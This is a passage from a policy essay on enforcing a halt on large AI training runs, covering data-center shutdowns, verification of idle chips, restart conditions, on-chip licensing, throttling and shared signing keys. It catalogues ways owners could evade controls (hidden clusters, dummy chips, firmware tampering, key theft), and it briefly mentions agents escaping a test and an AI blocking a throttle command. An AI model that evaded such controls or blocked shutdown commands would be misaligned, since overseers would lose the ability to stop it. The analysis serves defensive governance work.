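Disconnecting a very large site suddenly can also disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. Alberta's grid operator limits large loads to changes of 10 megawatts a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60. At Alberta's rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need 14 minutes to ramp down its 140 megawatts. If its computing fell in proportion to its power, it would do about 4 percent of the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in that time. An enforcement plan could allow a short ramp at the largest sites, because avoiding a regional blackout matters more than preventing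 that much computing.

### Unplugging a building or a server

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate the feasibility of two emergency shutdowns as "high": disconnecting a whole data center and unplugging particular chips or servers. They estimate each would take less than a year to put in place. That estimate covers design and introduction, not how fast a site would stop after an order.

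"High" means no major technological hurdle, as it does in the later grades by Barnett and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The technical rating is probably right for these two measures, since staff already unplug servers for maintenance, but the political assumption is much less certain. Both measures also involve an operator that wants to prove its chips are idle, so the ratings don't measure how well either would work against an unwilling one.

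Choosing between a full and a partial power cut is harder in shared buildings, because a full cut is easier to verify but also stops unrelated computers. Outsiders could check a partial cut without going inside if the AI chips' power or cooling needs were distinctive enough to measure separately. Scher and colleagues concede that moving the chips to separate buildings could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. Giving the AI racks their own circuits, meter and cooling loop inside the shared building would be a cheaper compromise.

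Important data centers usually have two or more independent power paths so that no single failure can stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, but this is optimistic for existing sites. A state that wanted a single point of shutdown would often have to install one and guard it against accidents and sabotage.

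### Who may stop the machines

A company can give its staff on site standing permission to stop a data hall. This is the fastest arrangement that relies on human judgment, because the person who sees the problem can act within minutes. Some stops will be needless, but short pauses waste little machine time. The permission has to protect employees who stop a hall by mistake, or staff will hesitate to use it.

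Requiring head office to approve a stop lets the company weigh evidence from all its sites before it interrupts customers. This matters when a training run spans several data centers and staff at each one can see only part of it. But approval takes time, and the executive who gives it may know less about the data hall than the technician asking for it.

Local and distant authority came into conflict during the Fukushima nuclear accident. On March 12, 2011, the day after the tsunami, workers began pumping seawater into the overheated Unit 1 reactor at about 7 p.m. About twenty minutes later, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, phoned from the prime minister's office and told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister hadn't approved. TEPCO's headquarters supported the executive. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to ignore what he was about to say, then ordered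 a halt over the video link to Tokyo, and the pumping continued. TEPCO told the public that the pumping had paused for 55 minutes and didn't correct this until May 26.

Yoshida was right to keep cooling the reactor, and his decision supports giving authority to people who can see the equipment. But he also convinced headquarters that he had obeyed an order when he hadn't. A data center manager could deceive a government in the same way, so a spoken or signed acknowledgment isn't enough to confirm a stop. Stopping the pumps could have made the accident worse, whereas chips without power cool down, so data center staff can have much more freedom to stop their machines than reactor operators have to stop their pumps.

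Resident inspectors don't depend on the company for their jobs, and a state has accepted a rival's inspectors at a sensitive site before. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. But they couldn't stop the production line, and a state may find inspectors with access to its circuit breakers much harder to accept than inspectors who only watch.

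An automatic trip cuts the power when a sensor detects a defined condition, such as a broken seal, a dead camera or more traffic between racks than the rules allow. It works at any hour because nobody has to make a decision. Meta's training run stopped every 2.8 hours, so one false trip a week would have raised the number of interruptions by less than 2 percent, though a false trip could stop work for longer than other interruptions if people had to approve the restart. False trips would do more harm in a hall that serves hospitals. A trip can respond only to what its sensors measure, and the site's own electricians can bypass it.

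These arrangements work best together. Employees and inspectors could each have the right to order a pause short enough that a mistake would cause little disruption, and automatic trips could cover the few conditions that sensors can measure reliably. A longer stop would need a decision from the responsible authority. A restart would need agreement from both the operator and the inspectors, so that no one person could end a justified pause.

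### When the staff work for the violator

On-site shutdown is less reliable if the party breaking the halt employs the staff who would carry it out. They could refuse the order, delay until the run saves its next checkpoint, or shut down one hall while the run continues in another.

If the company is violating the halt but the host state is not, the state can send police and its own electricians. They will need the site's electrical drawings, since they can't safely improvise with high-voltage equipment. The job will probably take them hours, though willing staff could do it in minutes. A state can shorten the delay by collecting the drawings in advance and requiring a clearly marked disconnection point that its officials can reach.

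Inspectors can also borrow a practice from industrial maintenance called lockout. Before repairing a machine, each worker puts a personal padlock on its open breaker, and nobody can restore the power until everyone has removed their lock. If an inspector added a lock beside the company's, staff couldn't turn the hall back on unless the inspector removed it or someone cut it off.

A padlock won't stop a government that has decided to break the agreement. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had placed at its frozen nuclear facilities in Yongbyon, and then expelled the inspectors. By the end of February it had restarted a reactor there. The seals gave other states early warning but couldn't prevent the restart. Other states would have less time to respond at a data center, because its operator might need only hours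 to restart the chips.

Even a state willing to stop a cluster may be badly prepared to do so. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states can't yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies, and answers only "maybe" on whether they could after five years of serious effort. Unannounced drills would provide some evidence of readiness. An inspector could pick a rack, ask the staff on duty to shut it down, and time them. But a successful drill doesn't prove that the same staff would stop a run their government wanted to finish.

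### Confirming that the chips stay off

Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would combine inspectors and tamper-proof cameras with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The combination is necessary because each method has gaps.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | The hall's demand has fallen | Generators that bypass the meter; a few hundred chips in a busy building |
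| Infrared images | The building is giving off less heat | Which machines are producing the remaining heat |
| Cameras | Nobody is touching the racks | Blind spots and replayed footage |
| Seals | Somebody has opened a rack or breaker | A skillful copy of the seal; anything that doesn't require breaking it |
| Chip counts | The registered number of chips is present | Dummy chips and undeclared chips elsewhere |
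| Repeat inspections | Faults in the other methods | Activity between visits |

Power readings are clearest when staff have opened the breakers, because the racks should then draw nothing. If staff have only canceled the jobs, the idle servers might still draw a fifth to a third of their normal power (est.), or 3 to 5 megawatts in Hall 4. A reading in that range could also mean that a quarter of the chips are working.

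In a shared building, ordinary variation in power demand can mask a small cluster. If the other computers draw 50 megawatts and their demand varies by 2 percent, an extra 1 megawatt wouldn't stand out. That would power about 700 H100s, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. Power accounting compares a site's actual draw with what its declared chips should use. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as only "medium" and note that it is difficult where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips, run together.

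Counting chips is also harder when they are off. A chip can prove its identity by signing a nonce with its private key, but only when it has power. Inspectors otherwise have to rely on serial numbers, which the owner may be able to forge. They could power up a small random sample of servers, disconnected from the network, and check their signatures. If the owner had replaced 10 percent of the servers with dummies, a sample of 30 would include at least one dummy about 96 percent of the time.

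Cameras at the doors help because large thefts are easy to spot. Hall 4 has 1,250 eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, or more than 160 tonnes in total. But under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start just above 16 H100s, and two people could wheel out three servers, with 24 chips, on a cart. Inspectors would also have to return at unpredictable times, because a fixed schedule would let the owner run the chips between visits.

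Unless the cameras cover the racks continuously, the longest gap between visits matters more than the average gap. Even a modest cluster of a thousand H100s could pass the training limit in 12 days, so monthly visits would be too infrequent.

### What to check before a restart

*The Law of Stop* points out that the staged return of Fable 5 depended on evidence that a new safeguard worked. A stopped cluster needs similar conditions for restarting, and the authority should include them in the original stop order so that the operator knows what to prove.

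Before anyone restores power, investigators should copy the logs and saved checkpoints to storage that the operator can't alter, because restarting may overwrite evidence. They should then establish what led to the stop order and whether the operator has fixed the cause. If agents escaped from a test, for example, the operator should show that it has closed the route they used. If the report was false, the operator shouldn't have to fix anything, but investigators should find out why the checks didn't catch it.

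Inspectors next compare the chips, seals and wiring with their records from the day of the stop. They also need to find any forbidden checkpoint, because a program could load it and continue the run from there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests periodically erasing clusters to delete hidden checkpoints. Once investigators have their copies, erasing a stopped cluster before the restart would do the same, though it can't remove checkpoints stored elsewhere.

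The operator should also declare what the chips will do. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check such a declaration later with little access. An inspector reads the code of the approved jobs once, confirms that they are running, and records their power use and network traffic. If later readings differ markedly, the inspector examines the code again. The restart is a good time to take the first readings because every job starts from a known state.

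The operator and the inspectors should both sign a written authorization that names the chips that may run, the permitted work and an expiry date. Staff can then start one rack, compare the readings and continue hall by hall, which also avoids a sudden jump in demand on the grid. If inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden training, the hall should stay off, as the MIRI draft requires, even after the operator has fixed the original fault.

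## Stopping chips from a distance

An owner who breaks a halt usually controls the people who could open the breakers, so enforcers may need a way to stop the chips without help from anyone at the site. They could send a running machine a remote command to stop. Or they could rely on an operating license, which is a signed, limited permission that the chip needs to work. If nobody renews the license, the chip stops by itself.

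### Commands and licenses

Data center operators use remote commands every day. An American company could cancel every job in Hall 4 near Montreal from its headquarters within minutes. But the command needs a working connection to the hall and software there that accepts and executes it. An owner who wants to keep training can unplug the cable or change the software. Staff who disconnect the hall to protect the weights also block any later remote command to stop.

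If an authority sends a shutdown command and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the chips are off or whether someone has disconnected them and kept them running. A licensed chip instead stops when it doesn't receive a renewal message. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the main reason for this approach, which is that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place that have no internet connection and sit behind shielding. If smugglers hid 1,000 licensed chips in a warehouse, the authority wouldn't have to find them. It could refuse to renew their licenses, perhaps because the chips had failed a location check.

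A command can take effect in seconds, but a licensed chip keeps running until its current license runs out. Lawful owners also need a steady supply of licenses, so a failure at the issuing office could stop thousands of their machines.

### Embedded security blocks

Petrie's design would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. It also keeps its own allowance, a count of the operations it may still perform. The cycle works like this:

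1. When the chip powers up, the allowance is zero and the block's operation doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip passes it to the license issuer, probably through the owner.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its operation until a new license arrives.

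Suppose a block receives a license for a billion operations, and the owner switches off the chip after 400 million. The remaining 600 million are lost, because the allowance starts at zero at the next power-up and the old license doesn't match the block's new nonce. This would be very useful in a halt, because nobody could use an unused allowance to restart a hall after its power was cut. In normal operation it would be a nuisance, because large clusters often restart faulty servers and each restart would need new licenses.

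The location checks described earlier depend on a private key that has to stay secret inside the chip. Petrie's main design avoids that weakness because each block contains only the issuer's public key, which is built into the circuit at the factory. An owner who reads that key still can't sign a license.

Most of the space in a block goes to the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then take 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a flawed block could stop legitimate work.

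The large number of blocks is meant to wear down an attacker, who has to disable every one without damaging the working circuits beside it. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a laboratory can cleanly disable a block 99.9 percent of the time. If each chip had 1,000 blocks, the laboratory would fully unlock about 37 percent of the chips it tried. With 10,000 blocks, it would unlock about one chip in 22,000.

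This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that the chip needs every block unlocked to be useful, but neither is certain. Identical blocks share the same design mistakes, so the same attack might unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. A partly unlocked chip might also be useful, since manufacturers already sell AI chips with some of their cores switched off. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

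The nonces must almost never repeat, or an owner could reuse an old license. Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, when every block receives two licenses a day for five years. The paper puts the number of past licenses at 36 × 10^12, but its own figures give a tenth of that:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10^12.

The printed number would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, which may explain the error. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches a past license is about 10^-26, instead of the paper's 10^-25. Both chances are negligible, so the error doesn't affect the design.

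A data center without an internet connection could still use the system. Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to about 10 kilobytes. If that is per chip, Hall 4 would have to send out 100 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. The operators of a secretive site might object, because stolen data is easy to hide in random-looking numbers.

Petrie mainly wants to prevent a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case, but that case may be the most important one for an international halt. The 10,000-chip threshold is also high, since 1,000 chips would be enough for a forbidden run.

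### Licensing through firmware

Embedded blocks require new chips, but Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a quicker version that would change only a chip's firmware. He took the basic idea, "offline licensing", from two other reports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a required license. The research institute RAND also proposed licenses that give each chip a limited amount of computing.

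According to Ansari, RAND noted that H100s already contain counters for operations and data traffic, and that designers could add logic to enforce a maximum set by a license. Ansari thinks this would be the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a hostile owner. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

In Petrie's firmware version, a license is a small signed file with the chip's identity number, a license number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. His example allows 10^15 cycles, or a little under a week at 1.75 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number, and accepts only a license number higher than any it has used. It then counts down the allowed cycles and halts at zero. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request the file by email and carry it to the chip.

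Since these licenses don't depend on a fresh nonce, owners could save them up and keep computing after a halt began. Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. Alternatively, the chip could send a new request containing random data every time it starts, much as the embedded blocks would.

The firmware version relies on three security features. Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version without the lock. Protected memory records which licenses the chip has used. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 has the first two. Rollback protection needs some protected memory, but Petrie couldn't tell whether enough was free to record licenses. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more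 robust version six months, and that deployment could begin within a year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. The manufacturer could also undermine the licensing by accident. If it signed one flawed release, the flaw could remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip that hadn't yet moved to a later version.

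Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021 after halving the speed at which a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outsiders had defeated the restriction on most of the affected cards. Petrie argues that licensing would probably be simpler than the mining limit because the firmware wouldn't have to recognize a particular kind of work. That would make the firmware easier to write, but a company could still accidentally release a version that removes the restriction.

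*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables or limits a chip in an unauthorized area. It presents such features only as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls. That is a reasonable goal for export control, where stopping nine smuggled chips out of ten is a success. But in a halt, the remaining tenth of a large stock could be enough for a forbidden run.

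### A second processor to supervise the chip

Petrie's licenses cover any kind of work, so a licensed chip could run a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training job. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious system, usually called flexHEG, that could tell the two apart. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block anything that broke the agreed rules.

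For example, the secure processors could limit the total computing in a training run. Each would attach a "receipt" to its intermediate results, recording how much computing had gone into them, and the next processor would add its share. The system could then halt a run at 10^24 FLOP without waiting for a report or an order. This would help greatly at the largest sites, which could pass the limit within hours. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that without the receipts, an owner could split a large run into pieces that each stayed under a chip's limit.

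FlexHEG could also include a dead man's switch. For example, the secure processor might block the chip unless it received a firmware update every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a permanently approved basic version of the firmware, so that authorities couldn't use updates to impose ever harsher rules. This version might only limit the size of clusters. That would protect owners, but the authority could never switch the chips off completely. This would probably be acceptable for a halt that targeted only large training runs.

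If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside. In the 2024 design, it would also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes disabling the chip optional.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that visible signs of tampering are enough to verify past use, because an owner who opened many enclosures would get caught. But these signs aren't enough to enforce a promise about future use. An owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break every enclosure and carry on computing, so a chip has to disable itself before the owner can use it again.

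Ansari considers visible evidence of tampering the right standard, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware is perfectly tamper-proof. This standard works if other states have time to respond. At Yongbyon, other states learned of the tampering from the broken seals, but the seals didn't keep the reactor off. A remote stop is supposed to work even against an owner who is willing to tamper openly.

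Self-destruction makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, Hall 4 would lose ten chips a year, worth about $310,000 in total. Sealed enclosures would also complicate repairs, which large clusters often need. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with high-level political support. Five percent of Hall 4's hardware cost would be about $16 million.

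A manufacturer could build the supervising processor into the AI chip or its circuit board, which would make it hardest to bypass. Others could add one to an existing server, perhaps by replacing the network card. Petrie and Aarne find this approach promising because it might not require the chip maker's help. But an added part is easier to separate from the chip. A network card can also monitor only the data that passes through it, so a server with eight chips might be able to keep working without a network connection.

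### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A complete shutdown stops everything on the chip, including work that nobody objects to. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) studied ways to slow AI work while leaving other programs mostly unaffected. It focused on the chip's memory system, because an AI model has to move large amounts of data in and out of memory as it runs.

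They tested ten possible controls in a software simulation of an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and chose four. The simulation covered both stages of inference: prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, and decode, when it produces the answer piece by piece. The table shows how much the strongest settings slowed the main test workloads.

| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
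|---|---|---|
| Reduce the cache that all cores share to one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Make that cache eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Let that cache send data at one-eighth of its normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Reduce access to each core's local memory to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

No single control severely slowed both stages. If an authority only shrank the shared cache, a model could still write answers at almost full speed, so a useful throttle would have to combine several controls. Most of the study's six ordinary programs, which included scientific and graphics work, slowed much less than the AI workloads. That difference could be useful where AI and other work run on the same chips.

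Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, and the chip could change settings in one clock cycle. The slowdown took full effect after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take only 57 microseconds, but either delay is too short to matter in a halt.

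These results are encouraging for a first study, but nobody has built a chip with these controls. The study used a real A100 only to help choose representative workloads, and it didn't simulate training. Training relies on large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so it would probably slow down too. Even if training lost 80 percent of its speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's limit in 14 hours instead of 2.8. The slowdown would give investigators more time but wouldn't stop the forbidden run.

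Al Ramiah and colleagues note that chips could also slow down severely, instead of stopping, when a license expires. If unlicensed chips ran at 1 percent of their normal speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take four months to pass the limit, but a cluster of 100,000 would take only 12 days. Chips in the largest clusters would therefore have to stop completely when their license expired.

The throttle would need a trigger, either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. The signed message would be a remote command, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI or its human operator might try to block it. If it were blocked, the chip would keep running at full speed. A designer could avoid this by making the slow setting the default and requiring a license for the fast one. The study assumes that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, so it offers no evidence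 about tampering by a state laboratory.

### How the designs compare

| Method | New silicon needed | Use on existing chips | Works offline | Reversible | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command to the operator's software | No | Yes | No | Yes, by another command | In everyday use with cooperative operators |
| Firmware licensing | No | Possibly, if the owner installs the update | Yes | Yes, with a new license | Proposal |
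| RAND's offline licensing, with adapted counters | Probably some added logic | Counters exist, but not the limit | Yes | Yes, with a new license | Proposal |
| Embedded security blocks | Yes, throughout the AI chip | No | Yes | Yes, with new licenses | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Yes, a second processor, plus an enclosure | Possibly, as an added part | Yes | A blocked chip can restart; a self-destroyed one can't | Early proof of concept |
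| Memory throttling | Yes, small additions to the AI chip | No | Only with a detector on the chip | Yes, almost at once | Simulation |

The methods that could be used soonest on existing chips depend most on the owner's cooperation. FlexHEG and the embedded blocks would give an authority much more power over an unwilling owner, but they still have to be built.

### Tampering

An owner can practice tampering on spare chips. The proposals address several kinds of tampering, but most of the defenses would only make an attack slower or more expensive.

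| Class of tampering | Published countermeasure | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a license | Fresh nonces or a protected record of used licenses | Keeping the record or the random numbers trustworthy |
| Replacing the firmware | Secure boot, rollback protection and signed reports of the installed version | A flawed release with a valid signature |
| Falsifying the usage meter | Several meters that check one another | Physical access to all of them |
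| Disturbing the chip so that a check fails | Detectors, varied timing and thousands of separate checks | Older chips with few such defenses |
| Altering the circuits | Very small features, locks placed beside essential logic and sealed enclosures | A state with advanced equipment |
| Extracting secret keys | Storing only public keys, or giving every chip different secrets | Designs that need a private key on the chip |
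| Sabotaging the design or manufacture | Audits and the dismantling of randomly chosen chips | A change that auditors don't recognize |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms, including some meant to resist quantum computers | Methods that a government keeps secret |

The most dangerous attacks are those an owner can repeat on many chips with little effort. A method that takes a specialist two days per chip would take 20,000 days to unlock Hall 4, or almost 55 years for one person. Fifty specialists would still need more than a year. A software trick that works on every chip could unlock the whole hall in an afternoon. Petrie therefore gives priority to attacks that work on thousands of chips with little effort, even when more sophisticated physical attacks remain possible.

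Ansari compares the risks of spreading locks across a chip with those of concentrating them in one place. Petrie's thousands of blocks provide redundancy, but they lie exposed, with no single boundary protecting them. FlexHEG's enclosure is easier to harden, but its supervising processor is a single point of failure. Sending all of a chip's data through that processor could also slow the chip, and nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown. Ansari favors adapting the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and using enclosed processors where the stakes are higher.

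Attackers could target the locks. In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, opposed kill switches in chips, arguing that they would create vulnerabilities that hackers and hostile states could exploit. This objection is strongest against a hidden command that can stop any chip at once. Petrie's design would be open to inspection and has no "off" command to steal. However, someone who destroyed all copies of the signing keys could eventually stop every chip, and a thief who copied the keys could license any chip.

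### What exists in December 2026

None of the license designs described here is a finished product, though some of the parts are on sale, including secure boot, the H100's counters and confidential computing. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers can activate later through its "On Demand" program. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a precedent for licensing, but a processor that unlocks an extra feature is much simpler than one that has to stop against its owner's wishes.

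FlexHEG had come closest to being built. In August 2024, its designers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. The MIRI draft prices an H100 at about $31,000, so the prototype must have used a far less powerful chip. The designers said the prototype wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements. A year later, Al Ramiah and colleagues still described flexHEG as a concept that needed several years of research.

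In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering, which includes Petrie's blocks and flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototypes. Ansari apparently gave little weight to the existing flexHEG prototype. A manufacturer could have made progress in private since then. But Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a major chip change takes about three years from design to rollout, so a new secure chip by December would be surprising. Firmware could appear sooner, but the manufacturer would have to sign it, and Nvidia has said it doesn't want a kill switch.

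### Chips already sold

Once a chip has left the factory, its owner can at most install new firmware or an additional part, because nobody can add security blocks to the chip itself. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law, or make it a condition for easier approval of future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make the warranty depend on it. Afterward, the chip could send a signed report showing that it had the new firmware and that the old version could no longer be installed.

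These incentives would work on a company that wants to buy more chips legally, but they would do little about smuggled chips, because an owner who bought chips illegally has no reason to install a lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. American authorities had broken it up by December 2025. At the MIRI draft's price, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days.

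New chips would eventually outnumber the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The study behind Ansari's timetable puts the earliest finish later, with 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

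Both estimates are probably too optimistic for a halt. H100s may be too slow to train models that compete with the best of 2032, but 1,000 of them will still need only 12 days to exceed the MIRI draft's limit. Petrie and Aarne also assume that the world's stock of chips keeps growing quickly, so that new ones soon provide most of the computing. If the halt itself limited chip production, the older chips would remain important for longer. States would then have to collect or destroy them, or keep them where inspectors can cut the power.

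## Who holds the keys to a remote stop

A licensed chip stops when its license runs out, so whoever signs the licenses can stop the chip by not renewing the license. If Hall 4 near Montreal needed new licenses every week, the signer could refuse the next batch, and all 10,000 chips would be idle within seven days. Petrie leaves the choice of signer open but suggests domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement.

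| Who signs | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Already knows its chips and signs their firmware | Its home government can order it to refuse |
| Host state | Can fit licenses to its own laws and hospitals | May be the party breaking the halt |
| Foreign state | Can stop a cluster that the host protects | Can switch off a rival during a trade dispute or a war |
| Treaty body | Applies one set of rules to everyone | Its members can paralyze it |
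| Several parties jointly | No single party can keep forbidden chips running | One refusal may stop everyone, depending on the rule |

A foreign buyer would see little difference between Nvidia holding the key and the US government holding it, because the government could write to Nvidia as it wrote to Anthropic in June. Retailleau's warning about being unplugged overnight would apply literally to chips that depend on a foreign license key.

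If a treaty body controls the licenses, a lot depends on what happens when it makes no decision. If the MIRI draft's Technical Body had to approve every batch of licenses, the United States or China could stop all the chips by vetoing one. But if licenses renewed automatically unless the body decided otherwise, each country could veto a refusal and keep its own chips running.

### Splitting the key

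A threshold signature lets several parties share control of one private key. Each of *n* parties holds a share, and any *k* of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature together. The chip needs only one public key and can't identify which parties signed. In a simpler version, each party has its own key and the chip counts the signatures.

Suppose *m* parties refuse to sign. That leaves *n* − *m* willing signers, and the chips stop if this number is smaller than *k*. The smallest group that can stop them therefore has

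*n* − *k* + 1 members.

The last column of the table assumes that each party's signing office fails independently on one day in a hundred.

| Signatures needed to run | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Shares a thief needs to run them | Days when nobody can issue a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | Either party | 2 | 7 a year |
| 3-of-5 | Any three | 3 | 1 in about 280 years |
| 5-of-5 | Any one | 5 | 18 a year |

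A 2-of-2 rule would suit the United States and China if each mainly wanted to be able to stop the other. Either could do so alone, but either could also freeze its rival's chips for unrelated reasons. Under 5-of-5, one worried government is enough for a halt, but a coup or a hacked office in any of the five countries could disable everyone's chips. Under 3-of-5, no single government can shut down everyone's chips, but one that discovers a forbidden run has to convince two others to stop it, and a violator with two loyal allies can keep its chips running. The figure of 280 years applies only to independent technical failures, because allied governments might well refuse together.

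Stealing *k* shares lets a thief run the chips, and destroying *n* − *k* + 1 shares disables them. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of parties, raising *k* makes theft harder and sabotage easier. Under 5-of-5, a thief needs all five shares, but a saboteur needs to destroy only one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers similar voting rules for updates to a chip's restrictions. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block an update alone, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the threshold for approval. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. With five votes and a threshold of three, two refusals still leave three votes in favor.

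A treaty could also combine the rules. For example, any one of five parties could pause the chips for 72 hours, after which three signatures would be enough to restart them. If each party could do this once a year, abuse could halt computing for at most 15 days a year. The chips would need a clock that their owners couldn't alter.

Companies already use threshold signatures to protect cryptocurrency, but Ansari rates joint control of training runs as "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype. It is also unclear who would choose the signers and what should happen if one doesn't respond.

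### Agreeing to run or agreeing to stop

A requirement that all five parties agree can have opposite effects. A single refusal stops the chips if all five must agree to let them run, but keeps the chips running if all five must agree to stop them.

The second rule can't rely on a stop order signed by five governments, because the owner could block the message, so designers would have to restate it as a rule about licenses. If *k* of *n* parties must agree to stop, the chips should run whenever they receive *n* − *k* + 1 signatures. If stopping requires every party to agree, any single signature is enough to run the chips. If it requires three of five, the chips need three signatures to run, which is the same as the 3-of-5 rule above.

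Aarne and Petrie suggest the unanimous version as a protection against abuse. A license from any one of several major states would be enough to keep chips running, so those states could disable someone's chips only by consensus. This could work well against smugglers, whom no major state wants to license. But it would be almost useless against a major state that broke the halt, because that state could license its own clusters.

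### Mutual vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licenses. This veto would give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect it to be used regularly. They compare the arrangement to a less explosive form of the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

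The threat wouldn't be equally strong on both sides. If one bloc had five million licensed chips and the other had one million, a mutual shutdown would idle five times as many chips in the first bloc. A bloc with a large stock of older, unlicensed chips would also have less to fear.

Aarne and Petrie describe a related system in more detail for flexHEG, the design in which a second processor enforces rules on the AI chip. A small group of major states would have to unanimously approve every update to the rules. Since chips would lock when their current update expired, any state in the group could threaten to shut down the whole industry unless the others met its demands. The threat would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly learned to unlock its own chips, because it could refuse to approve an update and be the only one still computing.

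To reduce this risk, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules without changing them. With only three approvers, two could still act together against the third. If any single approver could grant an extension, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. They suggest keeping each state's key in a sealed device that numbers its signatures and will not approve two conflicting versions.

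Majority extensions suit a halt that is already in the rules, because each extension keeps the ban in force. They help much less in an emergency, when chips may be running under rules that still permit the dangerous work.

### When a party leaves

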